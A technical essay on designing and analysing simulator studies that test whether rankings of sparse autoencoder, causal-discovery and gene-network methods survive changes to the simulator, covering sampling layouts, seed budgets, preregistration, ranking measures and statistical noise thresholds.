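A full factorial runs every combination of factor settings, so it can detect interactions among any number of factors. It also shows each factor's effect averaged over all settings of the others. Velev and Lessmann used this layout in causal discovery, with 1,536 combinations of seven factors. It is practical only when each run takes little compute. For SAEs, it would take 7,467 GPU-hours, or more than 300 days on one GPU, and most of that time would go to measuring interactions of three or more factors, which are often small.

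The version with only the lowest and highest levels takes 233 GPU-hours and still detects interactions of every order between those extremes. It would miss a method that does best in the middle of a range. Each of its variants also sets every factor to an extreme, so a ranking reversal in one of them may not matter for realistic settings.

### Random and Latin-hypercube sampling

One can also draw the variants at random, picking each factor's value independently from its range. With 60 variants, purely random draws leave gaps. If one divides a factor's range into 60 equal slices, each slice stays empty with probability (59/60)^60 = 0.36, so about 22 slices would have no variant.

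A Latin hypercube avoids this. For each factor, the program draws one value from each of the 60 slices and shuffles the values. The first variant takes the first value from every factor's list, the second variant takes the second value, and so on. The variants then cover each factor's whole range evenly, although they can still leave gaps in the combinations of values for two factors.

The chance of finding a reversal depends on how much of the space it occupies. If B beats A in 5% of the space, 60 random variants all miss that region with probability 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05. If the region is only 1% of the space, they all miss it 55% of the time. Sixty variants without a reversal are good evidence that reversals are uncommon in the sampled space, but they don't rule out a small region where the order flips.

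Fitting a model to the sampled variants also reveals interactions. A formula for A's lead with 21 coefficients (a constant, five slopes, five squared terms and ten products of two factors) can be estimated from 60 variants. The formula assumes that the lead changes smoothly. Estimating a separate interaction for every pair of levels would take 106 coefficients, too many for 60 variants.

The main drawback is that sampled variants usually differ in every factor at once, so when a ranking reverses on one of them, we can't tell which factor caused it. A follow-up can look for the cause by starting from that variant and resetting one factor at a time to its default. This takes five more variants and 36 GPU-hours. For a new study of SAEs, a sample of 60 followed by a few such checks seems a better use of computing time than either of the other layouts.

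### More variants or more seeds

For a fixed number of runs, researchers can choose between more variants and more seeds per variant. Let τ be the standard deviation of A's true lead across variants, and σ the standard deviation of the noise from one seed. With V variants and S seeds on each, the variance of the average lead is

τ²/V + σ²/(V·S).

Sixty variants with five seeds each and 150 variants with two seeds each both require 1,500 runs. The second term is the same for both designs, but the first is 60% smaller with 150 variants. More variants are therefore better for learning how the ranking varies across the space.

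With only one seed per variant, researchers can't separate noise from real differences. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs on a language model with three seeds each, and on several standard metrics a different SAE scored best with each seed. SynthSAEBench is much less noisy. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the spread over five seeds, it was too small to see for most SAEs. Two seeds per variant are probably enough there, with extra seeds for any variant where the order seems to flip.

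### Choosing the variants before seeing the results

Suppose methods A and B are equally good overall and each leads on eight of 16 variants. Anyone who reports only the eight variants where A leads can make A look like the clear winner, even if every reported number is real.

Pawel and colleagues demonstrated this with their invented prediction method, which they called AINET. It is a variation on elastic net, a standard form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful variables. In the study they had registered in advance, AINET performed almost identically to elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression. They then made it look superior in three steps:

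1. They changed the simulator, adding a nonlinear effect and settings in which only a few variables matter. AINET now beat logistic regression when data were also scarce.
2. They removed elastic net from the comparison, which hid the fact that AINET added nothing to it.
3. They reported only the conditions and competitors that favored AINET.

The first two steps are misleading because the researcher chose them based on the results. Individually, each step could be defended, since simulators should include nonlinear effects and no study can include every method.

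Pawel and colleagues list several less obvious forms of the same problem, such as tuning only one's own method, switching metrics, and trying random seeds until one gives the desired result. Another is adding simulated data until a difference becomes significant, which makes false positives more likely. They accept that people often need several rounds of simulation to learn how a method works. The remedy is to treat the early rounds as exploration and then run a final study with a fixed plan and new seeds.

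The way results are analyzed can also change the ranking. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzes a comparison of 13 methods for predicting survival on 18 cancer datasets. It considers eight subgroups of the datasets, two performance measures and four ways of handling failed runs. These give 64 combinations, before choosing how to average over datasets, and the paper uses such combinations to illustrate how much the ranking can vary. It also points out that readers of a published benchmark can't check when its authors made these choices.

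Even a small choice, such as how to score failed runs, can reverse a ranking. One of the two measures is an error score on which 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.25. Suppose a method scores 0.15 when it works but fails in 30% of its runs. If failures are left out, it beats a rival that never fails and scores 0.17. If each failure counts as a guess, its score rises to 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.18, and it loses to that rival. SAE studies likewise need a rule for scoring runs in which many latents end up dead, meaning they almost never fire.

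In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther recommend writing a protocol beforehand and choosing the number of repetitions based on the precision needed. For example, estimating a rate near 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 repetitions. SAE studies can't run nearly that many, but they measure continuous scores with little noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, the difference between two methods' mean scores, with five seeds each, has a standard error of about 0.006.

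Researchers can easily fix a sampled layout by publishing the ranges, sampling program and seed before training anything. Then nobody can pick variants by hand. Researchers still choose the ranges, so they should justify those separately. A rule for rejecting unrealistic variants should use only the generated data, not the SAEs' scores.

The plan should also name one main metric and one sparsity target, because the ranking depends on the combination. Chanin found that the F1 of Matryoshka SAEs peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 30, while the F1 of the four other architectures falls steadily as L0 rises from 15. Comparing them only at 15 would therefore favor the other four. MCC tends to rise slowly or level off as L0 grows, so the best L0 for F1 isn't the best for MCC.

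A metric can even measure different things on different variants. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), a standard benchmark for SAEs on language models, tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Chanin adapted it to SynthSAEBench and compared it with MCC. The rank correlation between the two was +0.90 on a variant with widely varying magnitudes and −0.10 on one whose features fire more often. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs, so both are rough. But if SCR tracks recovery on one variant and not on another, the ranking by SCR could flip while the ranking by recovery stays the same. Scoring recovery directly is safer on a testbed with known features.

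### Two opposite rankings on SynthSAEBench

Two teams using SynthSAEBench reached opposite conclusions about Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked them first of five architectures in feature recovery, while Korznikov and colleagues ranked them last of four. The table gives the second team's scores, where k is the number of latents an SAE may activate per input. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK enforces k only on average over a batch.

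| Architecture | Recovery, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

The teams agree that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations poorly, but they disagree about recovery. The 0.013 gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka at k = 20 could be noise, since Korznikov and colleagues report no error bars for these scores. The gaps between JumpReLU and Matryoshka at k = 20 (0.132) and between BatchTopK and Matryoshka at k = 100 (0.114) are less likely to be noise.

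Both teams used the same simulator, so the reversal probably comes from how they trained and scored the SAEs.

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures besides the three shared ones | standard L1, matching pursuit | TopK |
| SAE width | 4,096 latents | unstated; 3,200 in their toy model |
| Training length | 200 million samples | unstated |
| Auxiliary loss for Matryoshka | a new version designed for it | unstated, probably the usual one |
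| Sparsity target | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Recovery metric | MCC and F1 | mean maximum cosine similarity |
| Seeds | five | unstated |

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average cosine between each planted feature and its closest latent. Unlike MCC, it lets one latent count for several features, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and two SAEs with two latents each. The first SAE has one latent halfway between the features, with a cosine of 0.71 to both, and one useless latent. The second has one latent that matches a feature perfectly and one useless latent. The first SAE scores higher on MMCS (0.71 versus 0.50) but lower on MCC (0.35 versus 0.50). MMCS therefore penalizes blended latents less than MCC does.

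An SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features separately. If it learned 4,096 of them perfectly, the other 12,288 would have a cosine of about 0.13 with their closest latent by chance, and MMCS over all features would be only about 0.35. Matryoshka's 0.309 could therefore correspond to an MCC of about 0.8, in line with the first team's results.

But TopK's scores don't fit this explanation. With 4,096 latents, MMCS is highest when each latent covers four features. A direction midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so MMCS could hardly go far above 0.5, yet TopK reached 0.825. Korznikov and colleagues must therefore have used wider SAEs or averaged over fewer features. They say they kept the hyperparameters of their toy model, which had 3,200 latents, or 32 per dimension. At that ratio, an SAE for SynthSAEBench would have 24,576 latents, more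 than there are features.

Width also limits MCC. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post about raising scores on this testbed, describes an experiment in which a decoder with 4,096 latents received the true feature activations. Even with this perfect encoder, MCC reached only about 0.87. Recovery scores from SAEs of different widths are therefore not directly comparable.

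Many SAEs are trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents by making them reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. The early latents of a Matryoshka SAE, used alone, miss much more than the full SAE does, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute this loss separately for each group of latents. This gave better SAEs with fewer dead latents than the usual version did, especially at low L0. This difference could explain part of the reversal at k = 20, but it explains the result at k = 100 less convincingly, because dead latents should be less of a problem there and Matryoshka still came last.

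The sparsity target can't be the whole explanation, because both teams covered a range that includes 20. Training length could matter if Matryoshka SAEs learn more slowly than the others, but there is no direct evidence for that.

Neither team has isolated the cause. It is also unclear which architecture ranks first, because the first team never included TopK, and Chanin's later panel of 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench left it out too. TopK is a strong competitor, so omitting it can change the winner, whatever the reason for the omission.

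### The smallest experiment that would find the cause

As a first step, each team could compute the other's metric on the SAEs it already has. This requires no training because both metrics use only the planted directions and the latents' directions. If Matryoshka leads on MCC and trails on MMCS in the same SAEs, the choice of metric explains the reversal.

If the reversal remains, the next step is a small factorial experiment with the sparsity target fixed at 20. SAEs would be trained at all four combinations of the two teams' widths and training lengths. Korznikov and colleagues' code should contain their values. Each combination needs five SAE variants: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, and two Matryoshka SAEs, one with each auxiliary loss. With three seeds, that makes 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 60 runs, or 17.5 GPU-hours at the usual speed. Wider SAEs would take longer.

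Changing one thing at a time would eliminate only 15 of the 60 runs and would miss any interaction between width and training length. Such an interaction is plausible, since a wider SAE may need more training before its latents settle.

If Matryoshka drops below the other methods whenever the width changes, width is the cause. If it drops only with the usual auxiliary loss, that loss is the cause. If it drops only for wide SAEs with short training, both width and training length matter. If no combination reproduces the second team's ranking, the cause is something else, such as the sizes of the Matryoshka groups or a difference in software.

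### Constant and long-tailed firing rates

Korznikov and colleagues' toy model gives a cleaner comparison because they changed only the firing rates and kept the training settings the same. In the constant variant, every feature fires with probability 0.00625. In the long-tailed variant, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.000003 to 0.063.

Switching from constant to long-tailed rates cuts TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43% but raises the other three architectures' recovery from almost nothing to 7–9%. With constant rates, only 3 of the 3,200 features have a BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.8. The long tail therefore shrinks TopK's lead from nearly 100 percentage points to about 35.

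Rare features explain most of TopK's drop. In the long-tailed variant, half of the features fire less than once in 2,200 inputs, and almost all the features the SAEs recovered were frequent ones. If the SAEs learned features strictly in order of frequency, TopK's 43% would be the features that fire at least once in about 1,100 inputs, and the 8% for the other three would be those that fire at least once in about 35.

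Two variants can't show whether the lead would disappear with a longer tail. Both give the SAE exactly as many latents as there are features and set k to the true average of 20, which nobody could do on a language model. Part of TopK's lead might come from these ideal settings. Varying k and the width in the same toy model would test this, and such small SAEs should train quickly.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified setup because, on a real language model, TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights score nearly as well as fully trained ones. But they found the same for other architectures, which suggests that the metrics for real models can't detect good recovery. The result therefore doesn't show that TopK loses its advantage on real models. TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated and hierarchical features, and that is some evidence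 against their explanation.

### Retuning every method or freezing its settings

An SAE's performance depends on its learning rate, sparsity target, auxiliary loss and other settings. When the simulator changes, researchers can keep these settings or choose new ones for each variant, and the two options test different things.

With frozen settings, the study tests each method together with its settings, and can support a claim such as "JumpReLU with these settings beats BatchTopK with those settings on most variants". This helps someone who plans to copy the settings to a language model, where nobody can tune against the true features. But a method may lose on a new variant only because its settings suit the old one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold and two other settings for synthetic data, and designed the new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka. Both architectures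 may therefore have an advantage on the default variant that shrinks on other variants.

Retuning supports the claim that the best version of architecture A beats the best version of architecture B. The comparison is fair only if all methods get the same tuning budget. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, an AI agent searched for better settings and design changes for Matryoshka SAEs on the default variant, raising their F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and their MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Some of these changes altered the encoder, which goes beyond tuning, but the gains show how much a score can rise when only one method gets the extra work.

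Tuning also inflates scores through luck. If someone tries ten equally good settings and reports the best run, the expected score is about 1.5 standard deviations of seed noise too high. The score of a competing method that was run only once isn't inflated this way. To avoid this bias, researchers can tune with one set of seeds and score the chosen settings with another.

A study that retunes must also choose which score to tune for, and it should report that choice. Tuning for MCC or F1 uses the planted features, so the result is an upper limit that users of real models may never reach. Tuning for explained variance is possible on real models, but it can favor SAEs that blend correlated features.

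A middle option is to hold a rule fixed instead of a number. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered all firing probabilities, they lowered the SAEs' L0 in proportion. When they changed the number of dimensions D, they multiplied the training samples by (D/768)^0.6, which gives about 303 million samples at 1,536 dimensions and 103 million at 256. Such rules prevent the most obvious mismatches without a new search on every variant. Of these two rules, only the one based on D also works on real models, because their true L0 is unknown.

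Retuning five architectures on all 60 variants, with ten trial settings each, would add 3,000 runs and 875 GPU-hours to the original 438 GPU-hours. Running all 60 variants with frozen settings and retuning on only ten of them would add 146 GPU-hours instead. The protocol could specify five variants where the top two methods swapped places and five chosen at random from those where they didn't. If a swap disappears after retuning, the original settings caused it, but if it remains, the architectures probably respond differently to the simulator.

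## Measuring whether a ranking survived

After the runs, researchers have a score for each method on each variant. They still need a measure of whether the ranking held, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions from the same scores.

### Four measures and the decisions they suit

Kendall's tau, used above to compare gene-network rankings, is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

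The pairwise reversal rate is the share of pairs of methods that change order between two variants. Without ties, it equals (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that 20% of the pairs reversed. Unlike tau, it also works for a single pair. For example, someone deciding between two methods can count the variants, out of 60, on which their order differs from the default.

One can also count how often each method comes first. This is easy to explain but ignores margins, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2. The count also depends on which other methods are compared. If a strong method has a near copy in the comparison, the two split the wins, and a weaker third method can come first most often.

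The fourth measure is the loss from picking the winner on one variant and using it on another. It is the best score any method reaches on the second variant, minus the score that the first variant's winner reaches on the second.

| Measure | Decision it suits |
|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | whether a cheap simulator can stand in for an expensive one when ranking many methods |
| Pairwise reversal rate | whether to believe that one particular method beats another |
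| How often each method comes first | whether a claim to be the best method depends on one lucky variant |
| Loss from carrying over a winner | which method to use on data of an unknown type |

CausalArena's results on data with interventions show how two of these measures can conflict. Of the seven methods that can use such data, either TabCausal or GIES has the highest mean F1 in each family of causal models.

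| Method | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula | Times first | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2 of 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1 of 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

TabCausal comes first more often, but GIES is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which family their data resemble. TabCausal ranks first on synthetic models but is 0.12 behind the best method on semantic ones, whereas GIES is never more than 0.02 behind.

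The loss can also be zero when tau is well below 1. On observational data, many methods change places between the synthetic and formula models, but FoundCause leads on both, so carrying it over gives no loss. Carrying it over to the real datasets, where CDFM leads, gives a loss of 0.18. Such losses are somewhat too high when many methods are compared, because the best score on the second variant is partly luck. As with tuning, scoring the chosen method with fresh seeds removes this bias.

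Li and colleagues summarize their results with a pairwise win rate. For each causal model, they compare every pair of methods on F1 and on structural Hamming distance (SHD), count a tie as half a win, and pool the two metrics. This keeps a few extreme causal models from dominating the result, as they can in an average. But a method that returns few arrows can win comparisons on SHD.

A method's rank can change while its own score stays stable, so these measures differ from score stability. Li and colleagues also report how much each method's F1 varies across six ways of intervening, and SDCD is among the steadiest, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Yet it rose from last of seven methods to a tie for fourth when each row had several variables forced instead of one. Its F1 rose only from 0.380 to 0.385, but the F1 of methods above it fell.

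### Tau on five methods, and on all 18

Here are five of CausalArena's methods, with their mean F1 on observational data.

| Method | Synthetic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| SEA | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| AVICI | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Five methods form ten pairs. GIES stays ahead of the other four, and SEA and AVICI both stay ahead of PC, so six pairs keep their order. The other four pairs reverse, as CauScale falls behind SEA, AVICI and PC, and SEA falls behind AVICI. Tau is therefore (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

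Tau weights all ten pairs equally, although some orderings are more certain than others. Li and colleagues report the standard deviation (SD) of each method's F1 across causal models. With n models, the standard error of the gap between two methods is roughly √((SD₁² + SD₂²)/n), where n is 1,000 for synthetic models and 100 for formula models. The table shows the gap in standard errors for each of the six pairs without GIES. A minus sign means the second method leads.

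| Pair | Synthetic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauScale and AVICI | 15 | −8.6 | clear reversal |
| SEA and AVICI | 13 | −6.0 | clear reversal |
| CauScale and SEA | 1.9 | −2.6 | uncertain |
| CauScale and PC | 19 | −0.6 | uncertain |
| SEA and PC | 16 | 1.1 | uncertain |
| AVICI and PC | 1.6 | 5.5 | uncertain |

The reversal between PC and CauScale depends on scores of 0.22 and 0.21 on formula models, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 0.017. CauScale clearly beats PC on synthetic models, but the two are about equal on formula models. The ranking of AVICI and CauScale also reverses, and their scores are many standard errors apart in both families.

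Noise can also produce false agreement. SEA and PC keep their order, but SEA's lead on formula models is only 0.02, about one standard error. If we count only pairs with gaps of at least two standard errors in both families, four keep their order (all involving GIES) and two reverse, for a tau of 0.33. The standard errors assume that the two methods' scores are independent. But all methods ran on the same causal models, and a hard model is probably hard for most of them, so standard errors computed from the differences on each model would probably be smaller.

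The five methods are only an example, and another five would give a different tau. All 18 methods form 153 pairs, of which 108 keep their order, 37 reverse, and 8 are tied at two decimals in at least one family. Tau is (108 − 37)/153 = 0.46, or 0.48 in software that adjusts the denominator for ties. Between synthetic and semantic models, tau is 0.62.

A given positive tau is also stronger evidence of agreement when more methods are ranked. If five methods were ordered at random in the second family, tau would still be 0.2 or higher 41% of the time. With 18 methods, random ordering gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a value of 0.46 would be very unlikely by chance. The synthetic ranking is therefore informative about the formula ranking, but about a quarter of the pairs change order.

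Adding obviously weak methods to a comparison raises tau, because they stay at the bottom on every variant. A high tau over a long list can hide reversals among the few methods that anyone would consider using, so it helps to report tau for the leading methods separately.

### How large a gap has to be

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rarely have hundreds of runs to average over. Chanin measured how much noise this leaves in SAEBench's metrics. The audit covers metrics for real language models rather than a simulator, but anyone who compares rankings across testbeds needs the same calculation.

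The first test ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the same finished SAE, which was trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b. Any difference in the SAE's score between runs of an evaluation was therefore noise from the evaluation.

If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two SAEs, each scored once, has a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, to be significant at the 95% level. But an estimate s from five runs is uncertain, so the factor 1.96 becomes 2.78, from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The smallest reliable difference is then 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

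| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

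Sparse probing and sae-probes both train classifiers that use only a few latents, but sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of 5, which probably explains much of its lower noise. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts still work. When 10 latents are removed, the standard setting, the mean TPP score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is then 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

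Averaging over seeds lowers the threshold. Chanin gives 1.6s for three seeds per SAE and 1.0s for five, but the formula in the same paper gives about 2.3s and 1.5s, which are the values to use.

Even a difference above the threshold doesn't prove that one architecture is better, because rerunning an evaluation leaves out the randomness of training. Chanin's experiment with four similar Matryoshka SAEs and three training seeds includes it. The SAEs differed only in how many group sizes the training program drew at each step, from one to four. On nine of 34 metrics, each training seed had a different best SAE:

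- SCR with 5, 10 or 50 latents removed
- TPP with 10, 20 or 100 latents removed
- sparse probing with 1 latent
- sae-probes with 16 latents
- RAVEL cause

If each metric picked a winner at random, three seeds would produce three different winners 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics. The observed count of nine is therefore no evidence that these metrics are worse than random, but it shows that when someone trains each SAE only once, the winner they report can depend on the seed.

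Chanin also split the variation in each metric into parts due to the choice of SAE, the training seed and fluctuations during training. For sparse probing with one latent, the choice of SAE accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. The share due to the choice of SAE was clearly above chance for only seven metrics. Four of them measure reconstruction or the number of live latents, and the others are RAVEL disentangle and sae-probes with 1 or 5 latents.

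A metric can also rank SAEs consistently but incorrectly. TPP with 500 latents removed had the same winner for all three training seeds, but its score falls as an SAE trains, so an untrained SAE can look better than a trained one.

The metrics ranked the SAEs similarly only when the SAEs were very different. Chanin measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 among four SAEs that differed in architecture and sparsity, but 0.08 among four similar Matryoshka SAEs. In the Matryoshka group, the correlation between the versions of sparse probing that use 1 and 10 latents was −0.4. A single correlation means little with only four SAEs in each group, but the averages cover 30 metrics in the first group and 17 in the second.

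A study of simulator variants can use the same idea to find out how much agreement to expect. Researchers can train every method with two seeds on each variant, then compute tau between the two seeds on the same variant and between different variants. If tau is 0.5 between seeds and 0.45 between variants, the simulator's design has had little detectable effect on the ranking, and adding seeds would help more than adding variants. If tau is 0.95 between seeds, the same 0.45 between variants is strong evidence that some methods really do change order when the design changes.

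The number of comparisons also matters. Comparing every pair of five methods on 60 variants takes 600 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, a 95% threshold would still flag about 30 of these comparisons as real differences. Anyone who finds a surprising reversal should therefore repeat the comparison with new seeds before trying to explain the reversal.

### Reversals that come from the scoring protocol

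A reversal that is larger than noise can still come from the way researchers scored the methods. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measures how often this happens in gene-network inference. The study varies the evaluation protocol and the tissue, not a simulator. It uses real cells from human kidney, lung and immune tissue. Nobody knows the complete true network for these cells, so a reversal doesn't show which order is right.

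The study compares six methods, including GENIE3, GRNBoost2 and random baselines, and counts a reversal whenever two methods switch order.

| What changed | Reversals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate links count | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Reference network | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |
| How gene names are matched | 0 of 165 | 0% | 0–2.3% |

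A random reordering would reverse about half of the method pairs, so the rankings kept much of their structure. The choice of reference network had the largest effect. Changing the tissue reversed 4% of method pairs when all gene pairs were candidate links, but 31% when the candidates were only links from known regulators to known targets.

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all comparisons as independent, even though each method appears in many of them. Kendiukhov also worked from summary scores without repeated runs, so it's impossible to tell how many reversals are noise. A swap between two random baselines, for example, would be noise.

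Restricting the candidates usually raises the base rate, which is the share of candidate links that are true. A higher base rate raises precision for every method, so it might seem to explain the reversals. To check this, Kendiukhov writes the lead of one method over another as b × g, where b is the base rate and g is the lead divided by the base rate, called the discrimination gap. The change in the lead between two candidate sets is then

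(b₂ − b₁) × g₁ + b₂ × (g₂ − g₁).

The first term is the effect of the base rate and the second is the effect of discrimination. Suppose the base rate rises from 0.02 to 0.10 while g falls from 1.5 to −0.2. The lead then falls from 0.03 to −0.02, a change of −0.05. The base-rate term contributes +0.12 and the discrimination term contributes −0.17.

In every reversal that Kendiukhov found, the discrimination term reduced the original leader's lead and the base-rate term did not. The paper presents this as a finding, but it follows from the algebra. Since b is always positive, the lead can change sign only if g does, so the discrimination term must reduce the original leader's lead in any reversal. The base-rate term always increases that lead when the base rate rises.

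The formula also doesn't fully separate the two effects, because g can change when only the base rate does. Suppose two methods each return a ranked list of links. When method A has found half of the true links, it has also returned 0.1% of the false ones, and when it has found all of the true links, it has returned 50% of the false ones. For method B, the figures are 1% and 10%. If 1% of the candidates are true, precision averaged over these two points is 0.43 for A and 0.21 for B. If half of the candidates are true, it is 0.83 for A and 0.94 for B. The order reverses although neither method has become better or worse at telling true links from false ones. To rule this out, one could randomly remove false links from the larger candidate set until its base rate matches that of the smaller one, then compare the methods on both.

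When a simulator plants a denser network, the base rate is higher, and this alone can change a ranking by AUPR between sparse and dense networks. Reporting AUROC as well helps, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate.

Kendiukhov also tested whether a small lead predicts a reversal. A rule flagged a pair of methods as unstable if the lead was below a limit learned from the other two tissues. At its best setting, the rule caught 64% of the reversals, but only 24% of the flagged pairs reversed. A small lead is therefore a reason to run more variants, but checking the lead can't replace running them.

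### Finding where the winner changes

To help a user pick a method, researchers have to find the part of the factor space where each method performs best, which a reversal rate of 20% doesn't identify.

With two methods, the simplest approach is to regress the lead of one over the other on the simulator's factors. The winner changes where the predicted lead is zero. CausalArena gives a real example with one factor, the number of variables.

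| Variables | CDFM | CauScale | CDFM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.48 | −0.21 |

In a straight-line fit against the logarithm of the number of variables, CDFM's lead over CauScale falls by about 0.12 with each doubling and reaches zero at 33 variables. Interpolating between the results at 30 and 50 variables instead puts the crossover at 36. By either estimate, CDFM is better for small graphs and CauScale for large ones.

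The steeper the slope, the more precisely one can locate the crossing. Here, an error of 0.01 in the lead moves the crossing by about 2 variables. If the slope were a tenth as steep, the same error could put the crossing anywhere from 19 to 58 variables.

When several factors vary, the regression should include their products. In the earlier example, A lost to B only when correlation and superposition were both high. If correlation x and superposition y run from 0 to 1, the formula 0.05 − 0.10xy gives A's lead over B in all four cells. A loses wherever xy is above 0.5, for instance when x and y are both 0.8.

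Regression becomes awkward with many methods, since 18 methods have 153 leads to model. A Bradley–Terry model covers all the methods at once by giving each method i a strength πᵢ. The probability that method i beats method j on a randomly chosen variant is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so a method with strength 0.6 beats one with strength 0.3 two times out of three. Davidson's extension allows ties by adding ν√(πᵢπⱼ) to the denominator, and a larger ν makes ties more likely. With ν = 0.5, the same two methods win 54% and 27% of the time and tie the other 19%.

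The model uses only wins and losses, so it ignores how large the differences are, as *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) points out. If A wins by 0.01 on 40 variants and loses by 0.10 on 20, the model rates A twice as strong as B, although B has the higher average score. But the model can use incomplete rankings, which helps when some methods can't run on every variant.

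A single Bradley–Terry model assumes that the strengths are the same everywhere. Eugster, Leisch and Strobl (2010), in *(Psycho-)Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, dropped this assumption by combining the model with a decision tree. Psychologists had used such trees to find groups of people with different preferences. Eugster and colleagues put datasets in place of people and algorithms in place of the things people choose between. The procedure has four steps:

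1. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the datasets.
2. Test, for each property of the datasets, whether the strengths change systematically as that property increases.
3. If any change is significant, split the datasets on the property with the strongest change, at the value that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each group until no significant change remains or the groups become too small.

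They demonstrated it on two artificial datasets with 400 points each, which were alike in every measured property except whether a straight line could separate the two classes. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary, did well on the separable dataset and badly on the other. Two other, more flexible methods did well on both. The tree correctly split on the property that measures linear separability.

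The example is too easy to show how well the trees work in practice. Eugster and colleagues drew 100 subsamples from each dataset, so the test had 200 rows but only two datasets. With that many rows, almost any difference between the two datasets would look significant, and only one property differed. Someone testing simulators could make the same mistake by entering five seeds on one variant as five variants. They can avoid it by averaging over seeds first, so that each variant contributes one row.

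*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) applied these trees to a collection of real datasets. In one tree, the first split had to be whether the data are sequential, meaning that the order of a user's actions matters. A second tree had no such constraint. Rankings were largely stable across sequential datasets, but on the others they depended mostly on the number of users and the number of interactions. Such a tree can predict the ranking on a new dataset from the dataset's properties, without running any method.

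For simulator studies with many methods and factors, a tree is a good first analysis because it needs no formula for how the methods' strengths change with the factors. But it tests one factor at a time, so if B wins only when exactly one of two factors is high, the tree may find no change along either factor and never split. It also needs many splits to approximate a boundary that depends on a combination of factors, such as xy = 0.5, and 60 variants allow only a few. A regression on the lead of one top method over the other can then locate the boundary more precisely.

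### One winner or several

Eugster and colleagues write that rankings will vary between datasets "in all realistic benchmark scenarios". In 2022, Strobl and Leisch developed this into a criticism of comparison studies in general. They argue that researchers shouldn't expect one method to win everywhere, and that looking for the best method is the wrong goal. Finding out which kinds of data each method does well on would be more informative.

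The results from causal discovery and gene-network inference mostly support them. Even FoundCause, which led in all three of CausalArena's simulated families, did not lead on the real data.

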